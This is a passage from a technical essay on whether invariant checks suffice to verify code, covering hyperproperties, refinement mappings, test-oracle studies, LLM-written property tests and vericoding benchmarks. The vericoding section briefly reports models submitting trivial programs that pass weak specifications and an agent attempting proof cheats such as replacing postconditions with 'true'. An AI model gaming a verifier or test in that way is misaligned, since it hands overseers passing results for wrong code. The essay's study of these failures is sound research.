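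*Self-composition* turns some hyperproperties into invariants. The checker runs two copies of the program with separate variables and treats the pair as one larger program, so a single state contains two banks. The secrecy requirement then becomes an invariant of the pair: if the first customer started with the same balance in both copies and sent the same requests, the replies so far agree. The two runs above, run side by side, break this invariant as soon as one copy has replied "OK" and the other "Thank you".

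Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version of this result. If every violation of a requirement can be demonstrated with at most k finite runs, for some fixed k, then the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the program running together. The bank's secrecy rule needs two copies. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. Checking this takes k copies. If the system has to satisfy this for every k, no fixed number of copies is enough.

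Self-composition doesn't work for average response time. No finite collection of slow runs can prove that the overall average is too high, because enough fast runs would bring it down. A limit on the longest wait in each run would be an ordinary safety property, but it would be stricter than a limit on the average. Self-composition also fails for some forms of secrecy. One of them, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Deleting that third run from a program can make the program insecure, so forbidding bad behavior is not enough to express the requirement. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extended self-composition to a larger class of properties, which includes the security conditions of this kind that they had encountered.

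Secrecy also undermines the argument behind the sufficiency claim, because the chain R ⊆ K ⊆ S ⊆ W assumes that code is acceptable if each of its behaviours is. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit conforms, because the original system allows all its behaviours, but it reveals the secret every time.

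The bank has the same problem if its specification lets the program choose freely between "OK" and "Thank you". A program that chooses based on other people's balances conforms to that specification, and all four premises can be true of it. The engineers can fix this by requiring that the customer's own balance and requests determine the reply. A program that satisfies this rule still satisfies it if some of its behaviours are removed. Clarkson and Schneider show that the same is true of every hyperproperty that a finite set of finite runs can refute.

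### Pairing the program with its specification

Self-composition pairs a program with a copy of itself. The strongest case for the sufficiency claim comes from pairing a program with its specification.

Programs rarely store data in the form that a specification uses. Suppose the generated bank program stores no balances at all, only a ledger g of the amounts it has moved from the first account to the second. An *abstraction function* A converts the stored data into the balances it represents:

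A(g) = (70 − sum of g, 30 + sum of g)

An empty ledger represents (70, 30), and a ledger containing only 20 represents (50, 50). Abstraction functions come from Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*. He, Hoare and Sanders, in *Data Refinement Refined*, summarise his method as having two parts. The programmer proves that an invariant on the stored data is true at the start and after every operation. The programmer also proves that each operation changes the stored data in a way that corresponds to the intended change in the data it represents. A diagram makes the correspondence easier to see:

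```
 (70, 30)  --- transfer 20 --->  (50, 50)
     ^                               ^
     | A                             | A
     |                               |
    [ ]    ---- append 20 ---->     [20]
```

There are two routes from the bottom left to the top right. One can convert the empty ledger to balances and then make the transfer, or append 20 to the ledger and then convert. The diagram *commutes* if both routes lead to the same place. For any ledger g and amount n,

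A(g with n appended) = (70 − sum of g − n, 30 + sum of g + n)

and these are the balances that a transfer of n produces from A(g), so the diagram always commutes. If an operation left the ledger empty, one route would end at (70, 30) and the other at (50, 50).

The method needs both the invariant and the commuting diagram. The University of Washington's *Writing Rep Invariants and Abstraction Functions* describes a program that stores a set of characters as a string, with a "remove" method that deletes the first occurrence of a character. Removing "a" from "aa" would leave "a" in the set, but the method is correct when the invariant "the string has no duplicates" holds. A "remove" method that did nothing would also keep that invariant, so the commuting diagram is needed to rule it out.

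The two parts can be combined. Let the specification run beside the program and carry out its own transfer whenever the program handles a request. The combined state is (g, s), where g is the program's ledger and s is the pair of balances in the specification. The invariant is

A(g) = s

This relation is true at the start, and every operation keeps it true because the diagram commutes. The idle program breaks it at the first request, because s moves to (50, 50) while g stays empty. He Jifeng and colleagues merged Hoare's invariant and abstraction function into a single relation of this kind, called a simulation. Their version also covers operations with several permitted results, and it uses two kinds of simulation, which run in opposite directions between the program's data and the specification's. Finding a simulation of either kind proves a program correct, and every correct program can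 be proved correct by using both kinds together.

Checking this invariant is enough, in a sense, but the invariant refers to s, and s changes according to the specification's transfer rule, which includes the postcondition. The engineers are therefore still checking the code against the whole specification, one operation at a time, which is easier than considering whole runs. The history invariant a = 70 − D(h) is similar, since it restates the contract and adds the rule about repeats. Engineers can use the pairing in tests as well as proofs, as Datadog's engineers did when they ran a lookup table beside their generated version of Redis.

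### When a refinement mapping exists

Real banking systems run continuously and handle many requests at once, so a check has to cope with operations that are only half finished. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, describe *refinement mappings* as a generalisation of Hoare's abstraction function to such systems. A refinement mapping f takes each state of the program to a state of the specification. Abadi and Lamport require that

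- f leaves the externally visible part of the state unchanged;
- f takes the program's starting states to starting states of the specification;
- f takes each step of the program to a step that the specification allows, or to no change at all;
- f takes every complete behaviour of the program to one that meets the specification's liveness requirements.

The phrase "no change at all" allows for programs that take several steps to do what the specification does in one. Suppose the program debits one account and then credits the other, and customers can't see the balances in between. Let t be the money in transit, and let f(a, b, t) = (a + t, b). The program passes through (70, 30, 0), (50, 30, 20) and (50, 50, 0), which f maps to (70, 30), (70, 30) and (50, 50). In the specification's terms, the debit changes nothing and the credit carries out the whole transfer.

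A prover can check the first three conditions using single states and single steps. The liveness condition is about whole behaviours, and proving it generally requires an argument based on a quantity that can't decrease forever.

Ordinary invariants play a supporting role in these proofs. Lamport and Merz work through a system that receives integers and outputs their average so far. One version stores how many numbers have arrived and their sum, and another stores the full list. The mapping from the second version to the first computes the list's length and sum. Lamport and Merz warn that many readers will wrongly think the condition on steps is obviously true. The condition fails for a list containing something that isn't a number. The program can never reach such a state, but the proof needs an invariant to show this.

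A program can be correct even though no refinement mapping exists, because the specification's state may include information that the program doesn't store. Suppose customers see only their balances, which the specification defines from an internal list of all past transfers. A program that stores only the balances can still be correct. But balances of (50, 50) could result from one transfer of 20 or two transfers of 10, so no function can recover the list from the balances. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) gives a similar example of a program that stores only the largest number it has received, so the others can't be recovered. Adding a history variable to the program supplies the missing information.

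The specification may also make a choice earlier than the program does. Suppose it picks a random reference number when the bank accepts a request, but the program picks the number only when it prints the receipt. Nothing in the program's state at acceptance determines the number. Abadi and Lamport introduced the *prophecy variable* for this situation. It is a history variable in reverse, and holds a guess about what the program will do, here the number it will print. Their prophecy variables can also add idle steps to a program that takes fewer steps than its specification.

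Abadi and Lamport's main theorem is that these additions are always enough, under three conditions. If a program implements a specification, then someone can add a history variable and a prophecy variable to the program so that a refinement mapping exists, provided that

- the program is *machine closed*, meaning that its liveness requirements don't forbid any finite run that its step-by-step rules allow;
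- the specification has *finite invisible nondeterminism*, meaning that only finitely many sequences of hidden choices could explain any finite stretch of visible behaviour;
- the specification is *internally continuous*, meaning that one can recognise any forbidden behaviour from its visible part and some finite portion of the whole.

The condition on hidden choices rules out one way of adding liveness to a specification implicitly. Suppose the bank's specification sets a hidden timer to a whole number of seconds, with no upper limit, and makes the transfer when the timer reaches zero. Every transfer eventually happens, although the specification contains only rules about single steps. A prophecy variable would have to predict the timer's starting value from infinitely many possibilities. Abadi and Lamport don't allow this, because an unlimited choice of predictions could change the program's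 visible behaviour.

Specification writers can always meet these conditions for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport conclude that refinement mappings can always prove the safety part of a properly written specification. They say they don't know whether anything similar is true of liveness in general.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but someone still has to find it. Lamport and Merz write that the original prophecy variables were difficult to use even in simple examples, and that they never managed to use them in a realistic one. They propose a new kind that predicts which of a set of actions will happen next, and say it makes realistic examples "not too hard".

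### When checking invariants is enough

A list of invariants on the program's own state is enough exactly when the specification accepts every sequence in which each state satisfies the list. The bank's specification would then have to accept a jump from (70, 30) to (3, 97) that nobody requested. If the checker also has a reliable record of the past, invariants can express every safety property, including postconditions and the rule about repeated requests. Requirements that compare a fixed number of runs need that many copies of the program, and even then invariants can express only some of these requirements. To check that something eventually happens, with no deadline, or to check an average over all runs, engineers need another method or a stricter requirement.

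Specification writers can often tell quickly that a short list of invariants isn't enough by asking whether they would accept a program that does nothing. They wouldn't accept one as a transfer service, but they might if the program's only job were to stop two directions of traffic from having a green light at once. Lights that stay red forever satisfy that invariant, so a writer who objects to them wants something the invariant doesn't express.

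## How many faults invariant checks catch

A list of invariants can be a good check even if it allows many wrong outcomes, as long as the mistakes that programmers and language models make tend to break an invariant. Researchers have tested this by taking programs with known faults and counting how many each kind of check catches. The most direct comparisons used programs written by people. Studies of generated code have mostly used other checks, including some called "invariants".

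### Eight bugs in a search tree

John Hughes co-wrote QuickCheck, the library that pioneered property-based testing. His paper *How to Specify It!* (2020) compares five kinds of property on a *binary search tree*, which stores values under keys, such as phone numbers under names. At every branching point, smaller keys are on the left and larger ones on the right, so a search can skip one side. The program can insert, delete or look up an entry, or merge two trees.

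- The *invariant* is that every tree an operation returns has its keys in order. Hughes calls the properties that check it "validity" properties.
- The *postcondition* of an insertion is that looking up the new key gives the new value, and looking up any other key gives whatever it gave before.
- A *metamorphic property* compares two related calls. Inserting two entries in either order must produce trees with the same contents, unless the entries share a key, in which case the later one wins.
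- An *inductive property* relates a call to the same call on a smaller input. Merging the empty tree with a tree t must give t, and adding an entry to the first tree before a merge must have the same effect as adding it afterwards. These two rules settle the contents of every merged tree, provided that insertions alone can build every tree.
- A *model-based property* compares the tree with something simpler, here a sorted list of its entries. Inserting an entry into the tree and then listing the contents must give the same list as listing the contents first and then inserting the entry into the list. This turns the commuting diagram from Hoare's method into a test.

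All the validity properties would pass if every operation always returned the empty tree, because a tree with no keys has none out of order. Hughes adds that they would also pass if "insert" deleted the key instead.

He then made eight faulty versions of the program and tested each one with every property. The validity properties caught three of the eight.

| Bug | What the faulty program does | Do the validity properties catch it? |
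|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert throws away the old tree and returns only the new entry | No |
| 2 | Insert adds a second entry when the key is already there | Yes |
| 3 | Insert changes nothing when the key is already there | No |
| 4 | Delete returns only the part of the tree below the deleted key | No |
| 5 | Delete compares keys the wrong way round, so it works only at the top of the tree | No |
| 6 | Merge assumes that all the first tree's keys come before the second's | Yes |
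| 7 | Merge assumes the same whenever the first tree's top key is the smaller | Yes |
| 8 | Merge sometimes keeps the wrong value when both trees have the key | No |

The validity properties catch the bugs that put keys in the wrong place or store a key twice. The five bugs they miss all produce a well-ordered tree with the wrong contents. With bug 3, the program does nothing in some cases where it should act, like the bank program that ignores a transfer.

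Each of the eight bugs broke at least one postcondition, one metamorphic property and one model-based property. A single metamorphic property that combines inserting, deleting and merging failed for all eight. But Hughes found metamorphic properties individually weak and needed sixteen of them, whereas the model-based approach took one property per operation. However, someone has to write the model, and it may contain the same bugs as the program if it resembles the program too closely.

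### How many tests each property needed

A property that can catch a bug may still need many random tests to do it. Hughes ran each property that detects a given bug until it failed, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random seeds. Model-based properties needed 5.8 tests on average, metamorphic properties 56 and postconditions 77. The slowest model-based property took 9.8 tests on average to find its bug, and the slowest metamorphic property took 714.

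Two logically equivalent properties of the merge operation show where the difference comes from. The postcondition took 50 tests on average to find a bug that the model-based property found in 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, so it often misses the wrong entry, whereas the model-based property compares the whole list of entries in every test.

The choice of inputs also had a large effect. Hughes first drew keys from QuickCheck's standard range of integers, and in 79% of tests the key being tested was not in the tree. Most of the testing effort therefore went into confirming that inserting one key does not insert another. When he drew keys from a smaller range, the key was present in 55% of tests. Bug 3 appears only when a test inserts a key that is already in the tree, so the smaller range makes it much easier to find. For the same reason, metamorphic properties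 that exclude equal keys to keep the rule simple missed bugs that the full versions caught.

Checking invariants also helped to show when the test inputs themselves were malformed, which the stronger properties did not do. Hughes built his random trees with the program's own insert operation, so in the version with bug 2 the test inputs were malformed, and tests of delete and merge failed although both operations were correct. Checking that every generated tree satisfies the invariant revealed the cause. Hughes left bug 2 out of the timings because of these false alarms. He recommends using model-based properties together with validity properties when time is short.

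Hughes tested one small program and chose both the bugs and the properties, so missing five of eight bugs is not an estimate for software in general. The reason for the misses applies more widely, because many programs can return data that satisfies the invariants but is still wrong.

### Invariants taken from state machines

Researchers who study object-oriented software have compared invariants with stronger oracles in larger programs. Their tests usually come from a *state machine*, a diagram of a few named states and the events that lead from one to another. A stack, for example, has the states "empty" and "non-empty". They call the condition attached to each state its state invariant, so the state invariant of "empty" is that the stack holds no items.

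A test built from such a diagram also checks that each operation leads to the right next state. After pushing an item onto an empty stack, it checks the condition for "non-empty", so a push that does nothing fails. This check works like a rough postcondition, so it is stronger than an invariant that must hold at all times. It still misses a push that stores the wrong item, or one that does nothing to a stack that already holds something.

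In *Assessing and Improving State-Based Class Testing* (2004), Briand, Di Penta and Labiche ran three experiments comparing an oracle that checked the exact contents of objects with one that checked only the state invariants. The two differed significantly in cost and in how many faults they caught. *Better Testing Through Oracle Selection* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) summarises the experiments as showing that the exact oracle caught more faults, and that some faults came to light only when testers combined it with a thorough set of tests. Whether the extra detection justified the cost varied from system to system, so Briand and colleagues leave the choice to the tester, who should consider how critical and complex the component is and the budget for testing.

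Li and Offutt (2014) are more favourable to invariants in *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*. They kept the test inputs fixed and compared eight strategies for judging the results. One baseline detected only crashes and another checked state invariants. The other six checked various parts of the program's state, once or several times. Checking for crashes alone was not enough, but strategies that checked more of the state did not always reveal more failures, and checking the same state repeatedly helped only slightly.

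Li and Offutt conclude that, for tests generated from state machine diagrams, checking state invariants is "a reasonably effective low cost approach", and they recommend it to testers who are short of time. This is good evidence that a team with a state machine gets much of the benefit of a detailed oracle from one that takes less work. It does not support the full sufficiency claim, because Li and Offutt advise testers with more time to check outputs and parameter objects as well. The result also depends on having a diagram that records what should follow each event, which a team with only the invariants "the total stays 100" and "no balance is negative" does not have.

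*Empirical Evaluations on the Cost-Effectiveness of State-Based Testing* (Holt, 2012) reports detection rates for real faults. Holt took 26 faults from a field study at the engineering company ABB and planted them in a safety-monitoring component of a control system. Tests that followed the state machine could reach 15 of them. Across six ways of choosing tests, an oracle that checked both the state invariant and the program's own record of its current state caught 88% of those 15 faults. With this oracle, four of the six test suites caught all 15. An oracle that checked only the program's record caught 67% and cost about 13% less.

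The invariants considerably improved a very weak check and added little overhead. Holt did not compare them with an exact oracle, and the 88% excludes 11 of the 26 faults. Those 11 were *sneak paths*, in which the program responds to an event it should ignore in its current state. Tests that follow the diagram never send such events, so even the best of these suites caught only 15 faults. A separate suite that sent forbidden events caught the other 11.

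The study by Staats and colleagues may help to explain why checking more state does not always catch many more faults. They planted 200 faults in each of four Rockwell Collins avionics systems, then removed those that had no effect on behaviour. Their simplest oracle compared every output with its expected value, and the largest also compared every internal variable. With few tests, the largest oracle caught between 4% and 27% more faults than the simplest. With 1,000 tests, the gain was under 10% for every system. In one system the tester would have had to supply expected values for 79 variables instead of 2, and many of the internal variables revealed no new faults. Checking internal variables adds less when an oracle already compares exact outputs, which an oracle made of invariants does not do.

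### Properties written by language models

Language models have made properties easy to write, so researchers now have models write the checks as well as the code. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, from *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One model writes the code, and another writes property-based tests from the problem description. When a property fails, the first model receives the failure and revises its code. According to Maaz and colleagues, this works better than the same kind of loop with example-based tests. The improvement comes from the whole loop, so it doesn't show how much the invariants contribute on their own.

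Maaz and colleagues built an agent for a different purpose, finding bugs in existing software. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 popular Python packages. The agent reads the code and its documentation, works out what the code claims to do, writes properties and tests them. Its instructions recommend several kinds of property, and under "invariants" they give two examples:

`len(filter(x)) <= len(x)`

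`set(sort(x)) == set(x)`

Both compare an output with its input, so they are postconditions, but they are too weak on their own. A filter that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and a sorting function that drops duplicates satisfies the second because `set` ignores repeats.

The bugs the agent found broke several kinds of properties. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Non-negativity is a condition on the output alone and is close to an invariant. In a package of tools for Amazon's cloud, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks repeatedly returned the first chunk. The agent caught this by checking that the chunks recombined into the original dictionary. A third function should have given different inputs different hash values but gave all lists the same one.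 Detecting this bug requires comparing the results of different calls.

The agent produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that the model had scored highest, and judged 56% to be valid. In one of the mistaken reports, the agent had tested that a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The function returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar, which the maintainers said was intended. The property was too strong, and the agent had no way to know what the maintainers wanted.

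The 56% is the share of alarms that were right. The share of bugs that the agent found is unknown, because nobody knows how many bugs the packages contain. An earlier study by Vikram and colleagues (2023) comes closer to measuring premise 2. Models wrote property-based tests from the documentation of 40 Python functions, and Maaz and colleagues report that the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. If the documentation is the specification, the tests left most of it unchecked. The best model in the 2023 study was GPT-4, which is now very old.

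Naziri, Qin and colleagues used much newer models in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (October 2026). They ran an adapted version of the same agent, with Claude Opus 5, on ten established programs, including the GCC compiler and the PostgreSQL database. They had language models classify a sample of 500 of the resulting tests. In 47.5% of the sample, the main check was what they call an invariant of one output. Another 41% compared a run with a second run or with another implementation. The rest included checks that the program rejects invalid input and that decoding reverses encoding.

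Naziri and colleagues use "invariant" to mean more than a condition on stored state. They group invariant checks under "contract" oracles, a family that also includes tests that compute the expected answer from the input. For cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared the scheduled times with it. The strength of that test depends on the model's accuracy. For 78% of all the tests, the program's documentation stated the property being checked, so the agent was mostly turning existing specifications into checks.

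Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs that these tests found. Maintainers have confirmed 109, of which 65 were new, and have rejected 3. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results. In one PostgreSQL bug, a query for the first value in a range of rows returned "null", the database's marker for a missing value. Null is a legal answer to many such queries, so a condition on the answer alone could not have exposed the error. The agent's test also retrieved the full list of values in the same range, and the two answers disagreed.

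A check as weak as whether the compiler crashes can find faults that the agent's tests missed, if the inputs are good. MetaMut, a tool that generates programs to make compilers crash, found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found 4, with none in common. A documented rule can also be hard to check when the program's output does not show what it did. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not print how it read each line. The agent therefore wrote 1,000 settings first, the maximum that cronie allows, so that an error on the next line meant cronie had read it as a setting.

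People still had to separate real faults from false alarms. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures from the agent's tests, of which 9 were real faults. Of 30 failures from an older tool that does not run its own tests, 4 were real faults. A team that automatically rejected code whenever a model-written property failed would therefore reject a lot of correct code, unless it first removed the properties that are too strong.

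### Faults in generated code

None of those ten programs was written by a model on request. The largest count for such code comes from Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 solutions to Python exercises, half of them from descriptions deliberately made vague or incomplete. They compared each solution's outputs with those of a reference solution and found 73,785 faulty programs. They set aside 43,272 faults that were easy to catch, then kept only the hardest of the rest for each exercise and model, which left 6,066.

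A language model also wrote the tests, each of which pairs an input with an assertion about the result. To catch a fault, a test needs an input that makes the fault produce a wrong result and an assertion that fails on that result. Hamidi and colleagues assessed the two separately and found that the inputs exposed about a third of the faults, but the assertions detected only 1% to 2%. One reason may be that a model shown faulty code tends to write assertions that agree with what the code does, as earlier research suggests.

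Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code, gave the model the exercise description and inputs known to expose the fault, and asked it to write new assertions. For test suites chosen for their ability to catch small artificial changes to the code, detection rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but it stayed below 14% in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For suites chosen by how much of the code they run, the reported detection rates did not change. Hamidi and colleagues explain that only the assertions had changed and the inputs were the same. This result is still puzzling, because better assertions ought to catch more faults with the same inputs.

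The study deliberately kept hard faults, so its rates do not apply to generated code as a whole. It also tested assertions about particular inputs, not invariants. A person can write an invariant without working out the right answer for every input or looking at the code, so invariants may catch more faults in software such as a banking system or a database. They are less promising for the study's exercises, which ask for Python functions, because many such functions store nothing between calls and a wrong answer to one input is often the right answer to another.

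### Twenty invariants for a bank

The trial in InfoQ's article on specification-driven development is the closest match to the bank example. Language models generated two banking services, and five experienced reviewers looked for places where the code departed from the agreed design. An earlier inspection of the source code had found 11 such departures in one service and 10 in the other. Each reviewer examined one service with a specification that included twenty named invariants, and the other with only a description of its public operations.

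Reviewers found 52.5% of the departures on average with the list and 51.8% without it. When the experiment was repeated with language models as reviewers, in 90 reviews, they found 37.6% with the list and 37.7% without. Five people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the model reviews showed no benefit either. The list did help reviewers explain their findings. They tied 81% of them to a named invariant, and without the list they could not tie any to an agreed requirement.

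The article names four of the twenty, and most are not invariants in the strict sense:

- `assets_conserved` is a state invariant like "the total stays 100", as long as no money enters or leaves the bank.
- `transfer_moves_funds` is a postcondition.
- `transfer_atomic_on_fail` is also a postcondition. It requires a failed transfer to leave both accounts as they were.
- `transfer_idempotent` is the rule about repeated requests, which needs a record of the past.

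This list is therefore much stronger than "the total stays 100" and "no balance is negative". InfoQ does not identify who wrote the list. The reviewers read the code without running it, so the trial measured how well people and models apply the rules by reading. A program that checked the same twenty rules on thousands of generated requests might catch far more, but in this trial a suite of automated tests missed real defects that the reviewers found.

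The same author also tested whether writing a specification first improves the code. A weak model that wrote the banking service directly passed 23.8% of the checks, and asking for the specification and code in a single prompt made no difference. When the model wrote the specification first and implemented it in a separate step, the pass rate rose to 45%. There were only four runs, and the second step gave the model an extra pass at the problem, so the specification may not account for the whole gain. On ten simpler programming tasks, writing a specification first raised the pass rate of two stronger models from 59% to 92%. Asking them to think about unusual cases first, without writing a specification, raised it to 95%.

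## Generated code that is verified against too weak a specification

Several research groups now have a language model write code and a proof together, and a verifier accepts or rejects the pair. If the verifier has no faults, then premise 3 holds, and a program that passes but is wrong often points to a fault in the specification.

### The empty list

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, coined "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from an English description. They give a model a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. A script inserts the model's answer, checks for known ways of cheating and runs the proof checker. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts on most problems.

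Problem LC0033, which comes from an earlier Lean benchmark called CLEVER, should produce a function that sorts a list of whole numbers and removes duplicates. Write l for the input and r for the result. The specification is

for every x: x ∈ r ↔ (x ∈ l and count(x, r) = 1)
and r is in ascending order

Here ∈ means "is in", ↔ means both sides are true or both are false, and count(x, r) is the number of copies of x in r. A model submitted a function that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof.

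Whether the first line holds for a given x depends on how many copies of x the result contains:

| Copies of x in r | Left side | Right side | Does the line hold for x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | Always |
| 1 | True | True if x is in l | Only if x is in l |
| 2 or more | True | False | Never |

The empty list contains no copies of anything, so every x falls in the top row. The list is also in ascending order, because it has no two elements that could be out of order.

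The table also shows that the function passes if it returns any selection of the values in l, not necessarily all of them, sorted and with one copy of each. A comment in the problem file gives an example where [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123] should become [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. That input has six different values, and each can be present or absent, so the specification allows 2⁶ = 64 results, only one of which is right. Lean ignores comments, so the example did not keep the empty list from passing.

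The repair is easy to get wrong. One could move the brackets, to give "(x ∈ r ↔ x ∈ l) and count(x, r) = 1". But the line applies to every whole number x, and no list contains them all, so no program could pass. Swapping l and r in the original forces every value of l into the result, but it also allows a value from nowhere as long as it appears at least twice, such as [7, 7] for an empty input. This version is exact:

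for every x: (x ∈ r ↔ x ∈ l) and count(x, r) ≤ 1
and r is in ascending order

If the original formula is the specification, premise 1 is false because the formula is incomplete. If the specification is the English request and the formula only lists conditions to check, premise 2 is false. The formula enforces "in order" and "no duplicates", which are conditions on the result alone, much like invariants. The missing condition is that everything in the input must appear in the output.

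### Why a search ends at weak answers

The model may have had no information showing that its answer was wrong. In their main experiments, Bursuc and colleagues withheld English descriptions and also unit tests, because a model can easily write code to fit the tests. The model was given only the formula, which the empty list satisfies.

A model that understands the request can still produce a trivial program because it is easier to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but struggle with proofs. They also let a model change its implementation between attempts so that the proof would be easier. A sorting function that always returns the empty list needs only a few lines of proof, whereas one that actually sorts needs an argument about how the sort works.

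Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and produces 90 correct programs and 10 trivial ones that the specification wrongly allows. If the model finds proofs for 18 of the correct programs and 9 of the trivial ones, a third of the accepted programs are wrong, compared with a tenth of all attempts. These numbers are invented, but a proof rate of one in five is close to what the best model achieved in Lean.

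The benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues kept 10,868 of them after quality checks. In 2025, at least one of nine models solved 82% of the Dafny problems, 44% of the Verus problems and 27% of the Lean problems. The best single models solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

Bursuc and colleagues exclude 4,006 FVAPPS problems from their Lean figures and report them separately, because the FVAPPS specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of those problems, about twice its rate on the other Lean problems. The two sets differ in other ways, so weak specifications may not explain the whole gap. Still, a verification score can be high because the specifications required very little.

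Bursuc and colleagues also inspected five successful answers for each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The benchmark's specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros would satisfy it. In another case, the original Dafny specification left some functions undefined, and the model that translated it into Verus filled them in. Its function for splitting text into lines always returns the single word "dummy".

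These percentages apply only to problems that a model solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably less common among the unsolved problems. Bursuc and colleagues kept defective specifications in the benchmark because repairing them is part of real verification work. They point out that each one is still a valid task, though not the one intended.

The script that looks for cheating can't catch a trivial answer. It rejects proofs that tell the verifier to assume the conclusion, and it stops a model from replacing a postcondition with "true". Spiwack's agent tried similar cheats in the SAT solver trial. The trivial answer to LC0033 leaves the specification unchanged and adds no assumptions, so it passes the script.

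Bursuc and colleagues added English descriptions to about 150 problems from one source and found no significant change in how many programs the verifier accepted. But a function that returns the empty list counts towards that number as much as one that returns the right list, so the experiment doesn't show whether descriptions make trivial answers rarer.

### Programs with no postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "percentage verified" hides three separate questions:

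- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the program's postcondition refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

One example is a method that should return the maximum of a list. Suppose a separate specification file defines a condition called MaxCorrect, which is true only of the real maximum. If the method has no postcondition, nothing requires its result to satisfy MaxCorrect. The verifier still checks other properties, such as whether the method finishes. If those checks pass, it accepts the method whatever number it returns.

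Now suppose the postcondition does mention MaxCorrect, but someone defined MaxCorrect as "the result is at least 0". The method returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], and the verifier accepts it. The answer to the second question is now yes, but the specification doesn't capture the request.

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use the same task to distinguish full postconditions from partial ones, which accept every right result and some wrong ones. Put together, the two sets of examples show how a postcondition for the maximum can fall short:

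| Postcondition | A wrong result that it allows for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|
| None | Any wrong number |
| The result is at least 0 | 0 |
| The result is in the list | 3 |
| The result is at least as large as every element | 20 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every element | None |

Adding "and at least 0" to the last row would make it too strong, because it would reject −2 as the maximum of [−5, −2, −10].

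To measure how often programs lack a postcondition, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In this method, a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and ran the method on three sets of programming exercises.

| Exercises | Attempts that the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | Attempts that passed the tests |
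|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The prompt is a likely cause, because it shows the model a list of expected results and an example with no postcondition. Dafny assumes those results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues fault the practice of summarizing the method by the verifier's acceptance rate, rather than the method itself, whose designers never asked for postconditions.

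Most of the HumanEval programs were right anyway. On the harder exercises, acceptance and correctness came apart. The verifier accepted 9,731 programs for LiveCodeBench v6, but only 5,819 attempts passed the tests, so at least 3,912 accepted programs, or 40%, did not pass. (Of these, 283 failed to compile into Python or to run in the test setup.)

The 1.9% figure is easy to misread because Vempaty and colleagues' check is purely syntactic and only looks for a postcondition that mentions a name defined in the specification file. A useful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result equals 2x", therefore fails the check, while one that refers to a condition defined as "true" passes. The 5.3% figure is more informative because the other 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition for Dafny to prove.

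Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline, called VCG, that counts a component as verified only if its postcondition refers to the specification. One agent splits the problem into components, and others write the specifications, code and proofs in Dafny, which a compiler then translates into Rust. In the Rust experiments, Vempaty and colleagues counted a program as fully verified only if every component passed.

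On the MBPP-Rust benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) still failed hidden tests. On contest problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. These failures were only 5.96% and 3.33% of all attempts, but a team that used only verified code would face the higher rates.

A failed test doesn't by itself prove that the specification was at fault. The compiler may have mistranslated the program, the code that feeds it inputs may have a bug, the program may have run out of time, or the test may be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause. A mistranslation would violate premise 4 but not premise 1.

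Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a fuller set of checks, which includes running the postcondition on known right and wrong answers. So in many cases the code seemed right but its specification did not. This matters for teams that keep the specification and regenerate the code, because the next program could satisfy the same specification and be wrong. The figure doesn't separate specifications that were too weak from those that were too strong.

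### When the model also writes the specification

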